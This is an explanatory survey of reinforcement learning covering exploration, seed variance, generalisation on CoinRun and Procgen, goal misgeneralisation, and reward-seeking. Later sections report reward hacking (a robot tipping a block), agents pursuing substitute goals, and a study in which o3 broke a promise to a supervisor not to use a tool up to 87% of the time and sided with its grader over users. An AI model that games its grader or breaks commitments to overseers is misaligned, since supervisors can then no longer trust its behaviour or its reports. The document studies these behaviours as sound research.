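Berseth proposes a way to tell whether an agent is limited by exploration or optimisation when nobody knows the best possible return. If the agent never has good episodes, the problem is exploration. If it has them but its policy doesn't reproduce them, the problem is optimisation, because the agent isn't learning enough from its experience.

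Berseth trained PPO and DQN with four random seeds on tasks that included simulated robots, Atari games, MinAtar and Craftax. The agent's best experience is the average return of its top 5% of episodes, either from the whole of training or from recent data only. The aggregate measure is

$$\frac{\text{best experience}-\text{learned policy}}{\text{best experience}-\text{initial policy}}$$

On five Atari games chosen to represent the full collection, this came to about 0.68, so the policies kept only about a third of the improvement from the agents' best episodes. This is in line with the two- to threefold gap reported earlier. HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, showed hardly any gap. On Montezuma's Revenge, the learned policy scored close to zero, although the top episodes scored far higher. The gap grew when Berseth used larger networks or added a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states.

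Luck can account for a large part of such a gap. If a policy's returns follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 50, its top 5% average 203, so it would show a twofold gap even if it were optimal. The gap can be larger when successes are rare. If a policy succeeds by luck in one episode out of 20, its top 5% of episodes are all successes, and their success rate is 20 times the policy's average. An exploration bonus could also widen the gap just by making the agent's behaviour more varied.

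The paper deals with chance in several ways. Averaging over the top 5% of episodes is less sensitive to luck than taking the single best one, and using recent data leaves out old successes. Berseth also replayed the best action sequence in deterministic versions of MinAtar games, and the learned policies still scored lower. These results are the strongest evidence that the gap is real, but DQN's random exploratory actions caused part of it. When Berseth turned them off, the policy did well in Breakout and Space Invaders, and in Breakout it came close to the average of its top 5%.

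For games with random outcomes, it would be better to compare against the top 5% of many fresh episodes from the final policy, because luck would then affect both sides equally. The size of the gap on full Atari is therefore uncertain. There is stronger evidence that agents sometimes fail to learn from good data, as the primacy bias experiments of Nikishin and colleagues showed.

### Seeds, implementations and statistics

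Rare reward also makes results vary from run to run. In the tree, the first success takes a million episodes on average, but one run in 20 succeeds within 54,000, and one in 20 still has no success after 3.1 million. These runs could use the same correct program and differ only in the random seed, the number that determines the program's random choices.

The random seed can matter even when reward is plentiful. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, Irpan (2018) describes training an agent to balance a pendulum, a task with three input numbers, one action and a reward that rises steadily as the pendulum nears the vertical. Three of ten seeds failed, and Irpan counted that as working. In a published experiment on HalfCheetah with a sparser reward, about a quarter of the runs failed. Irpan argues that because an agent generates its own data, one that finds good examples early improves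 quickly, while an agent without them increasingly predicts that any deviation will fail.

If an algorithm's true failure rate is 30%, an experiment with five seeds has a 17% chance of showing no failures and a 16% chance of showing three or more. Two researchers could therefore test the same algorithm and reach opposite conclusions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters*, by Peter Henderson and colleagues, documented such problems in 2018. As Irpan summarises it, carefully chosen seeds can produce confidence intervals that don't overlap, so five may be too few to show a significant difference. Multiplying the reward by a constant could also change performance considerably, and different implementations of the same algorithm performed differently with the same settings.

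In 2021, Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, which addresses the statistics of results that vary between runs. Their RLiable software reports aggregate scores across many runs and tasks, including the interquartile mean (the mean of the middle half). If seven of ten runs score 1 and three score 0, the mean is 0.7, the interquartile mean is 0.9 and the median is 1. A measure that resists outliers can also hide failures, so it helps to report several measures.

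Reporting has improved unevenly since then. In *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying*, Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026) used ten seeds for each MinAtar game, evaluated each over 100 episodes, and gave all three summaries. For Craftax, where each run takes a billion steps, they used five seeds. Better statistics make unreliable training easier to detect but do not make it more reliable.

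### Ways off the plateau

The flat-landscape argument assumes that the agent starts with no useful knowledge and gets no feedback on the way to the reward. Providing either one can make the problem much easier.

A shaped reward gives credit for progress. If the tree gave a reward of 1/20 for each correct choice, every episode would be informative. But the designer has to know what counts as progress, and the agent may exploit mistakes in the definition. Irpan describes a robot that was supposed to lift a block and stack it on another. Its reward depended on the height of the block's bottom face, so the robot learned to tip the block over. A shaped reward can also lead to a mediocre solution that is hard to leave. One HalfCheetah agent, rewarded for speed, learned to move forward while lying on its back.

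A demonstration can replace the search, since one recording of the rewarded branch contains everything the agent needs. The first version of AlphaGo combined the two approaches, using supervised learning first and then reinforcement learning.

A curriculum arranges tasks from easy to hard. If the agent starts one choice away from the reward, then two, and so on, each stage takes about two episodes and the whole tree about 40. But whoever sets the starting points must already know the rewarded branch. The corridor requires less knowledge, because one in 20 evenly spread starting points is right next to the goal. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* shows more generally that a suitable starting distribution can replace deliberate exploration. In competitive games, self-play can provide a curriculum without a designer, because the opponent improves along with the agent.

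Starting from a competent policy increases the success rate the most. An agent that makes each choice correctly with probability 0.9 gets all 20 right in 12% of its episodes, compared with one in a million for random choices. Pre-trained language models can provide such a starting point. The success rate still falls exponentially with the number of choices, however, and with 200 choices the same accuracy gives one success in about 1.4 billion episodes.

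### Exploration through retrying

Nishimori and colleagues start from the observation that exploration pays only if the agent gets another chance. Their objective, ReMax, scores a policy by the best of $M$ tries, averaged over the agent's uncertainty about the rewards. Suppose exactly one of two actions pays 1, and the agent thinks there is a 75% chance that it is action B. With one try, it should always choose B. If it chooses B with probability $p$ on each of two tries, the expected best result is

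$$0.75\,\big(1-(1-p)^2\big)+0.25\,\big(1-p^2\big)$$

The objective is highest at $p=0.75$, so the agent tries A a quarter of the time without any exploration bonus. When the agent knows the rewards for certain, the best policy is again to always choose the better action.

The practical version, RePPO, modifies PPO and allows the number of tries to be a non-integer. On MinAtar, it worked best with values between 1.2 and 1.4, and beat versions of PPO with bonuses for entropy or unfamiliar states. It matched PQN, the Q-learning agent described earlier, on the median and interquartile mean, and had a higher mean. On Craftax, RePPO with a value of 1.2 reached 11.87% of the maximum reward, about the same as the 11.85% reached by PPO with an entropy bonus and a similar critic. A value of 1.4 did worse, at 10.79%.

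RePPO doesn't solve the problem in the tree. Its update weights an action by how much its return is expected to exceed the best of the other tries, so the weight is zero when every return and every estimate is zero. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that their agents' behaviour looked more like random variation than deep exploration. They suggest modelling uncertainty explicitly, for example with several critics that can disagree about actions the agent has rarely tried, instead of relying on the critic's fluctuations during training, as RePPO does.

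## Performance in situations not seen in training

An agent that explores well and trains reliably may still learn a policy that works only in situations it was trained on. For example, it may master ten levels of a video game and fail at an eleventh that it has not seen.

### The generalisation gap

Let $\theta$ stand for everything that can vary between environments, such as the layout of a game level, and let $R_\theta(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in the environment with settings $\theta$. A probability distribution $\Theta$ over these settings defines a family of environments. The designer draws $n$ of them for training. *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2019) defines the generalisation gap as the expected value of

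$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}R_{\theta_i}(\pi)\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Theta}\big[R_\theta(\pi)\big]$$

The generalisation gap is an agent's average return in its training environments minus its average return over the whole family of environments, which researchers estimate by testing the agent in newly sampled environments. If an agent completes 98% of its training levels and 71% of new ones, the gap is 27 percentage points.

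When the test levels come from the same generator as the training levels, the gap between training and test performance is a form of estimation error, with each level counting as one example. An agent that plays 100 levels for a billion steps still has a sample of only 100. Other tests draw levels from a different distribution. *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (2024), for instance, trains agents on 500 levels of a platform game and tests them on harder ones. These two kinds of test roughly match Jang's weak and strong generalisation.

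Whether an environment counts as new depends partly on how it is described. A single game with random starting positions can also be described as a family of games without randomness, one for each random seed. An agent that memorises a few seeds can fail on the others, and an agent that handles every seed can still fail in a similar game.

### What makes a fair test

Testing an agent in its training environment can't reveal either failure. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, much as Atari games present them. Each agent started every episode on the first level, moved to the next when it succeeded, and had to start again when it failed. In most games, the agents became competent at the first several levels. But when the researchers replaced the fixed sequence with random ones,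 they found that the agents had learned almost nothing that applied to other levels. High Atari scores are therefore weak evidence of generalisation, even though they are good evidence that training worked.

A fair test must also allow a single policy to be optimal in every training and test environment, a condition proposed in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*. Image classification meets this condition almost automatically because each picture has its own label, but a reinforcement learning test may not. For example, a designer might vary gravity in a robot simulator while the robot observes only its joint positions and velocities. The best action for a given observation then depends on gravity, so no policy that reacts only to the current observation can be optimal at every gravity setting.

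The designer can add gravity to the observation, or give the agent a memory so that it can infer gravity from its recent movements. Memory restores the condition only approximately, since the agent has to move before it can infer gravity. The earlier corridor, in which someone moved the reward to the other end, also violates the condition unless the agent can see where the reward is.

### CoinRun and Procgen

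*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced a game called CoinRun to measure the gap between an agent's performance on its training levels and on new ones. The agent starts at the left of a level and earns its only reward by reaching a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle ends the episode. A program generates each level from a number, so the supply of levels is practically unlimited.

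Agents trained with PPO for 256 million steps on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, or on an unlimited supply. They used either a small network with three convolutional layers or a deeper one called IMPALA. The table gives the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five runs.

| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, new levels | IMPALA, training | IMPALA, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
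| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 500 levels, the gap is 27 points for the small network and 19 for the deeper one. The deeper network generalised better, although a richer class of functions should tend to raise estimation error. In the last row the gap is almost zero, but the small network still fails on a tenth of the levels, which must be due to its capacity or its training.

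Other games needed far more training levels. In randomly generated mazes, an agent with memory solved 99% of its 16,000 training mazes but only 87% of new ones, and the gap closed only with about 128,000 training mazes.

Procgen, the benchmark that Cobbe and colleagues published a year later, contains 16 games with generated levels, including a version of CoinRun. Agents overfitted strongly to small training sets in almost all of the games, and closing the gap between training and test performance took as many as 10,000 levels. The standard test trains agents on 500 levels, or 200 in an easier version.

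In many of the games, scores on the training levels also rose once the training set was large enough, whereas in supervised learning more examples usually make the training set harder to fit. The researchers attribute this to a varied set acting as a curriculum, because skills learned on easy levels help with hard ones. They also trained PPO on only one difficult level in each of eight games. Its average return was zero after 200 million steps, so variety can also help with exploration.

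### What a Procgen gap measures

*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) questions how people interpret Procgen results. Keshari trained PPO agents on 200 levels of eight games for 8 million steps, tested them on 100 new levels, and compared each score with that of a player who presses buttons at random on the same levels.

It also tested each agent both by sampling actions from the policy's probabilities and by always taking the most probable action. The table shows four of the games.

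| Game | Random play, new levels | Sampled actions, new levels | Most probable action, new levels | Gap with sampled actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 | 1.55 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 | 0.02 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 | 1.22 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 | 1.54 |

A small gap between scores on training levels and new levels can mean that an agent has learned little. In CoinRun the gap is practically zero, but judging by their scores (a coin is worth 10), the agents reached the coin in only about 57% of levels, old or new. In Heist the gap looks moderate, but the score on new levels is no better than chance. In a longer run of 25 million steps with different settings, the Heist score on the 200 training levels rose to 6.94, while the score on new levels stayed at 3.00.

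The rule for choosing actions matters just as much. In Miner, the same trained networks score five times as much as random play when they sample their actions, but only about half as much as random play when they always take the most probable one. In FruitBot, always taking the most probable action works better, so no fixed correction converts one score into the other. Keshari suggests that an agent without randomness may repeat a failing route forever, while random variation eventually breaks the loop. The study didn't isolate this cause, but an additional test gave little support to another explanation, that agents split their preference among buttons with identical effects.

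Keshari examined the code behind 12 earlier Procgen projects. All 11 that test on new levels sample the actions of their policy gradient agents, though in nine of them the evaluation code doesn't explicitly choose to do so. Comparisons within such a project are therefore consistent, and Keshari doesn't claim that any published number is wrong. But a gap reported without a reference score may be a poor measure of generalisation. The original Procgen paper's curve for easy Heist ends near 2 on new levels, which is also close to chance. The 2018 CoinRun results are less open to this doubt, since solving 98% of new levels is far above what random play achieves.

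The study has one author and covers half of the games, and its small training budget makes its agents weaker than most published ones. Random play is also an easy baseline to beat. Cobbe and colleagues had trained agents that couldn't see the screen, and these scored about 5 in the easy version of CoinRun, so a score of 5.72 is barely better than playing blind.

### Uncertainty that training hides

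In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue that standard training produces agents that act as if they were certain, for example by repeating a route that keeps failing. They argue that this makes generalisation harder in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning.

Suppose an agent must name the object in a picture. A wrong guess costs 1 and the agent tries again with the same picture, while a right guess ends the episode. For a new picture, the agent's training supports a belief of 0.6 that it shows a shirt and 0.4 that it shows a coat. There are at least four ways to act on that belief:

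- **Repeat the best guess.** The agent is right at once in 60% of cases and wrong forever in the other 40%. With a limit of 20 guesses, it makes 8 wrong guesses on average.
- **Rule out failed guesses.** The agent says "shirt" and, if that is wrong, "coat". It needs at most two tries and makes 0.4 wrong guesses on average.
- **Flip a coin each time.** The agent makes one wrong guess on average.
- **Choose at random with the best probabilities.** Without a memory, the best an agent can do is choose each label with a probability proportional to the square root of its belief, here 0.55 and 0.45. It then makes 0.98 wrong guesses on average.

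If only one guess were allowed, as in ordinary classification, saying "shirt" would be the best policy and the exact strength of the agent's belief wouldn't matter. With repeated guesses, it matters a great deal, but training gives the agent no reason to learn this, even if it has a memory. Once the agent knows the label of every training picture, its first guess during training is always right, so a policy that repeats wrong guesses earns the same return as one that rules them out.

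The picture fully determines the right answer, so in principle the agent observes everything it needs. Its limited training nevertheless leaves several possible environments open, and it can't see which one it is in. To make this exact, let $D$ be what the agent learned about its training environments, and $P(M\mid D)$ its belief that the true environment is $M$. If that belief follows correctly from the data and a correct prior, the expected return at test time is

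$$\mathbb{E}_{M\sim P(M\mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big]$$

where $J_M(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in $M$. This is the return in a partly observed task that begins by secretly drawing an environment. The best policy for such a task generally needs a memory, because each failure is evidence about which environment the agent is in.

The best policy in a new environment can be one that was inferior in every training environment. Ghosh and colleagues imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. Looking through the windows of each enclosure works 95% of the time in any zoo. Reading the zoo's map works every time in the training zoos, so the robot learns to read maps. But looking through the windows would work better in new zoos if the robot misreads more than 5% of their maps.

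Adding randomness everywhere doesn't always help. In the tree with 20 left-or-right choices, suppose the reward is at either the far left or the far right of the last layer. The best policy without a memory picks a side at random and then keeps going that way, which succeeds half the time. An agent that does this but turns the wrong way 10% of the time at each of the 19 later choices succeeds only 7% of the time. An entropy bonus doesn't distinguish the first choice from the later ones, since it rewards randomness whether or not the agent is uncertain.

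Ghosh and colleagues tested the guessing game on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, each with one of ten labels. They trained DQN on 10,000 pictures and compared three agents with the same training performance: DQN, a version that guessed at random after a first mistake, and a classifier that ruled out failed guesses. On new pictures, DQN did worst because it repeated its mistakes.

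LEEP, an algorithm built for Procgen, trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels. Each policy maximises its own return but is penalised for differing from a combined policy. The combined policy gives each action the highest probability that any of the four assigns to it, then rescales these probabilities to add up to 1, so an action that only one policy favours stays available.

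With 200 training levels and five seeds, LEEP scored higher than PPO on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same on BigFish. With only 50 Maze levels, PPO's score on new mazes fell during training to below that of its untrained starting policy, while LEEP avoided the decline. Four separate policies without LEEP's penalty scored higher than PPO but lower than LEEP, so the benefit didn't come only from having several networks.

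The guessing game shows clearly that the problem exists. The Procgen results are less direct evidence, because LEEP could also help by making behaviour more varied in general. Keshari's findings also make any advantage on Heist hard to interpret without a chance score. The argument is weaker when there are many training levels, since the agent then has less to be uncertain about.

### Failures traced to their causes

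*Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner, 2025) studies problems simple enough that the cause of a failure can be identified, which a low score on new levels doesn't show. (The paper appeared online in December 2025, but its references stop in 2023, so the experiments are probably older.) The problems come from classical planning, in which a domain fixes the rules and each instance specifies the objects, the starting state and the goal. In the Blocks domain, for example, the agent stacks blocks into a given tower.

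The agents trained on small instances and were tested on larger ones, so the test distribution differed from the training distribution. In Gripper, where a robot with two grippers moves balls between rooms, the agent trained with up to 9 balls and was tested with up to 50. The available actions change with the number of objects, so the policy scores possible next states instead of actions. It uses a graph neural network, which passes information between related objects and can handle any number of them.

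Actor-critic training nearly solved six of the ten domains. One version learned from all possible next states and then always moved to the most probable state it hadn't visited. Its policies solved every test instance in those six domains, 11 of 14 in Grid, 8 of 22 in Logistics, 12 of 15 in Reward and 15 of 22 in Spanner.

In Logistics, trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages to different cities. The policy must recognise whether the vehicle carrying a package is already in the package's destination city. This relation links more objects than the network's architecture can handle, however long the network is trained. When Ståhlberg and colleagues added the relation to the state description, the policy solved 91% of the test instances.

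The rest of the difficulty came from the objective. Simple general plans exist for Logistics, but finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, so no compact policy is likely to find it in every instance. Training for the shortest plans therefore teaches the network behaviour that can't generalise to large instances. When the researchers changed the objective to reaching the goal without looping, the policy solved every test instance, with plans only 11% longer than the best known ones where a comparison was possible. This explanation is incomplete, because finding the shortest plan is also NP-hard in Blocks, where the original method solved every test instance.

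Grid has the same two problems, but the researchers hadn't yet shown that the same changes fix them there. In Reward, the agent collects items on a grid, and the nearest item could be too far away for a 30-layer network to measure the distance.

The policy failed in Spanner for a different reason. The agent walks along a corridor and must pick up enough spanners to tighten the nuts at the end. If it leaves too many behind, it reaches a dead end, a state from which it can't succeed. The network could represent the difference between dead ends and safe states, but training apparently sampled too few dead ends. When exact values from a table replaced the learned critic, the policy solved every test instance.

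All ten domains give the agent a clean list of objects and relations, and the policy also needs the set of states that can follow the current one. An agent that sees only a screen would have to learn both. The results still show that standard reinforcement learning can produce skills that transfer to much larger problems when the representation and the objective are suitable.

### Comparing the remedies

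Training on more varied environments has the strongest evidence for improving performance in new situations. Increasing the number of CoinRun training levels from 500 to 16,000 raised the deeper network's success rate on new levels from 80% to 98%, and the maze results followed the same pattern. However, this method requires a way to generate environments, and the training covers only the kinds of variation that the generator produces.

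When training levels are limited, changes to the network and the training procedure can partly compensate. With 500 CoinRun training levels, Cobbe and colleagues reduced the gap between training and test performance using four techniques from supervised learning: a penalty on large weights, dropout (switching off random units during training), batch normalisation and data augmentation (covering random rectangles of the screen with random colours). Combining three was only slightly better than using the best one alone, which suggests that the techniques address much the same weakness.

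Augmentation also requires knowing which changes preserve the correct action. Covering a patch of background usually preserves it, but mirroring a CoinRun screen would put the coin on the left and reverse the correct direction.

Random behaviour during training, from either occasional random actions or a larger entropy bonus, helped more than any of the four techniques. These more random agents trained for twice as long as those with the weight penalty, so the comparison isn't quite equal. A possible reason for the benefit, based on Ghosh and colleagues' argument, is that a somewhat random agent is less likely to get stuck repeating a mistake. Keshari also cites a 2023 study by Ev Zisselman and colleagues that improved Procgen results by taking exploratory actions at test time.

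World models, another name for learned environment models, could supply variety where no simulator or generator is available. In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) trained one on recorded play from seven Procgen games, then trained an agent entirely on the model's predictions. Half the time, the agent started from a random recorded state and played an imagined episode of random length. Otherwise it returned to starting points where earlier episodes had gone better than its value estimates predicted, since it probably had more to learn there. The agent did better on new levels than agents trained with earlier methods that also learn from recordings. This doesn't show that imagined levels are as good as additional real ones. The model learns only from the limited recordings and can be wrong about anything they leave out.

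*The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* warns that a world model trained to reproduce images may concentrate on textures and backgrounds, which could speed up learning in known levels but hurt performance in new ones. To handle differences between known and new levels, the 2024 study that tested agents on harder CoinRun levels used a model that adapts its representation. Its predicted images included newly appearing enemies that the other models missed, but an agent also needs a good policy to avoid them.

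Agents that plan with an imperfect model also risk aiming for states they cannot reach. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that most agents that plan by imagining target states accept these targets without checking whether they are reachable. Training agents to estimate reachability and reject unreachable targets significantly improved several kinds of planning agent.

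## Keeping the skill but pursuing the wrong goal

Most of the agents that failed on new levels failed through incompetence, for example by repeating a losing route. But an agent can also cross an unfamiliar level skilfully and arrive at the wrong place. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defined it and gave the first experimental demonstrations. Under this definition, an agent trains on a reward $R$, which expresses the intended goal. After some aspect of the environment changes, the agent still acts capably but appears to maximise a different reward $R'$, so it earns little of $R$.

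The coin-collecting game CoinRun can illustrate this failure and two that resemble it:

| Failure | What the agent does in a new level | Reward it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | Hits an obstacle and reaches neither the coin nor the end | Low |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Dodges every obstacle, runs past the coin and reaches the end | Low |
| Wrongly specified reward | Does the same, but the designer, who wanted coins, wrote a reward for reaching the end | High |

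An agent that runs past the coin can therefore be a case of goal misgeneralisation or of a wrong reward, depending on which reward the designer wrote. The generalisation gap doesn't distinguish goal misgeneralisation from lost skill, because both lower the score on new levels.

### Why a correct reward may not be enough

The argument that a correct reward can still produce the wrong goal has four premises:

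1. Several goals fit the training rewards equally well.
2. Training does not choose among them by what the designer intended.
3. The goals come apart in some new situation.
4. The agent's skill carries over to that situation even though the intended goal does not.

When the fit is perfect, the second premise follows from the first. A policy gradient update depends on the reward function only through the reward values the agent receives. If "get the coin" and "reach the end" would have given the same rewards in every training episode, swapping one for the other would leave every update unchanged and produce the same network.

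Something other than the reward must then determine which goal the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues expect the agent to learn a substitute goal when that goal relies on simpler features than the intended one, or is achieved more often. The agent's starting behaviour can matter too. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer effect, in which training amplifies the behaviour that was already more common. None of these factors guarantees that the agent learns the wrong goal, and Langosco and colleagues present their conditions as necessary but not sufficient.

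The third premise depends on where people use the agent, since the wrong goal causes no failure if the coin never moves. The fourth is plausible because jumping and dodging help the agent reach either the coin or the end wall. Training on more varied levels gives the agent more practice in those skills, but it can't teach the agent to prefer the coin to the wall if the coin always lies beside the wall.

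### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO on CoinRun levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end. When the coin was at a random reachable place in the test levels, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. The test was fair because the coin was visible and a single policy could have been optimal in both kinds of level.

An agent that ignores the coin still bumps into it often, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their agents missed the real coin somewhat less often than they would have missed an invisible one, so they may not have ignored it completely. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the test on 50,000 changed levels, and the standard agent got the coin in 59% of them. That was less than four percentage points above the baseline, and avoiding monsters and lava could alone account for the difference.

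The researchers then placed the coin randomly in some of the training levels. Doing so in just 2% of them greatly improved the agents' behaviour in the test levels, and more randomisation helped further. The 2% change had this effect even though an agent that always runs right would lose the reward in only about 0.8% of its training episodes, assuming it happens to get the coin in 59% of the randomised levels.

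In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues, who coined the term, replicated the experiment and varied how far the coin could move. Agents trained with coins spread over the last 20% of each level went on to collect coins placed anywhere.

We can't infer from the coin result how much variety is enough in general. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. When they let the cheese appear within a region around that corner, the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

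Two of their other tests show that the substitute goal needn't be a place. One agent, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Another agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Its training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

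### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether a designer could predict such preferences from an agent's training history. They trained PPO agents to reach an object in small random mazes. The object was black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, plus, diamond or ring. Some agents trained on one object and others on one and then a second, with 3 million steps per object. This gave 108 agents. The researchers added another 190 whose training also included a distractor, an object that brought no reward.

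They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, if any. They used all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including a new colour and two new shapes, and ran 100 episodes per pair.

The agents chose between objects fairly consistently, although nothing in their training required it. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score and assumed that the probability of choosing one object over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the preferred object in 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

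Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds. Black, the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence.

Agents also kept preferences from earlier training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still sought out blue objects and diamonds. If the two training objects shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature and left only a weak preference for the new feature. In that case, reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably.

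Brown and Young explain these effects with a model called latent policy gradients. It treats an object's value as the sum of the values of its features. Each training stage raises the value of the rewarded object to a fixed target and shares the increase among its features. In a simplified version, the target is 1, all values start at zero, and colour and shape share each increase equally:

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
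|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Training on the red diamond already gives the red cross a value of 0.5, because both are red. Only 0.5 remains to be added, so the cross shape gets 0.25 instead of 0.5.

The full model allows some features to be learned faster than others and lets training on one feature affect another. It uses the same 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents. The next table compares its prediction error with that of simpler methods. The error is the KL divergence between predicted and observed choices, which is zero for a perfect prediction.

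| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Treat all outcomes as equally likely | 0.368 |
| Use only the last training stage | 0.204 |
| Use both stages but ignore their order | 0.153 |
| Full model | 0.151 |
| Fit separate scores to each agent's observed choices | 0.092 |

Knowing the earlier training stage improves predictions a great deal, but the order of the stages adds little on average. A version fitted only to agents with one training stage predicted the choices of agents with two, with about half the error of assuming that all outcomes are equally likely.

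The study used one network design, one algorithm and one type of maze, and trained each agent with a single random seed. The preference for shapes probably comes from the convolutional network, since earlier research had found the same bias in image classifiers. The yellow-gem result shows that agents can prefer colour over shape in other settings. The study therefore supports the claim that goal generalisation has a predictable structure more strongly than it supports any particular ranking of features.

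### Do agents come to seek reward itself?

Obtaining reward is a goal that fits the training data perfectly. A designer can separate "reach the end" from getting the coin by moving the coin away from the end wall, but can't make a training level in which an agent obtains the reward without being rewarded. Adding more varied levels therefore doesn't penalise an agent that seeks reward.

Alex Turner argued in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that trained agents will mostly not pursue reward. Turner's test is whether an agent reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. The argument, which concerns policy gradient methods such as PPO, runs as follows:

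1. Reward acts on an agent by strengthening the computations that led to rewarded actions.
2. An agent that earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin is mostly processing information about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens those computations.
3. If the agent later discovers a button that delivers reward, it has no strengthened tendency to press it.
4. A sufficiently capable agent that wants tidy rooms would also foresee that pressing the button could change what it wants, and would avoid it.

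Turner argues that selecting for agents that get a lot of reward doesn't ensure that they pursue reward, because training selects equally for everything that accompanies it, such as reaching the bin. Evolution likewise selected for genetic fitness but produced people who care about other things. Theorems that guarantee convergence to the policy with the highest reward don't show that agents will pursue reward either, because they assume far more exploration than a real agent could survive.

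One commenter agreed that learned policies probably don't purely optimise anything. But they doubted the deviations Turner describes, because deep reinforcement learning typically searches for policies that achieve a lot of reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* considers reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that needs no unnecessary intermediate reasoning, but says the same of several related goals.

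Turner also identified two cases in which the argument is weaker, both of which apply to today's language models. If an agent trains on many different tasks, all of them could strengthen reasoning about reward, while habits specific to one task are strengthened only occasionally. The essay also does not analyse agents that start as pre-trained language models. Such a model has already been trained on text about graders and tests, so reinforcement learning can strengthen reasoning about reward from the start.

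### Measuring reward-seeking in o3

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They report the results in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) and a longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automatic process that scores the model's answers.

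A grader's preference stated in the prompt could look like a test, so the researchers changed the models' beliefs by further training on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks. One copy of the model read that the grader favours one style of code and users favour the opposite. A second copy read the reverse. For a style $f$, grader $G$ and users $U$, the measure is

$$\text{gap}=\text{rate}_f(G\text{ wants }f,\;U\text{ want not-}f)-\text{rate}_f(G\text{ wants not-}f,\;U\text{ want }f)$$

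A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The conflict is necessary because a model that read only about the grader's preference might infer that users share it, and follow it to help them. To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gaps showed that each model favoured the party it was trained to please.

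Across 14 coding evaluations, o3 increasingly favoured the grader during training, while its preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little. The largest reported effect came from a task in which the model promises a supervisor not to use a tool but can finish the job only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke that promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents in which the grader rewards honesty |
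|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before reading any documents, so the documents' main effect was to make it honest when it believed honesty would score well. That honesty could therefore disappear when the model believes that the grader rewards something else or that no one is grading.

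This is evidence against applying Turner's conclusion to language models, although the promise test doesn't show that the model values reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues' definition also covers a model that pleases its grader to protect some other aim. The results come from a single training run and mostly concern programming, and the researchers can't rule out that differences between the documents favoured one party. The blog post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reports a similar experiment on the open model Olmo 3, before and after training with verifiable rewards, in which the effect did not appear. The effect may depend on the model or its training, so the o3 result doesn't establish a general rule.

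### Why varied training could favour reward-seeking

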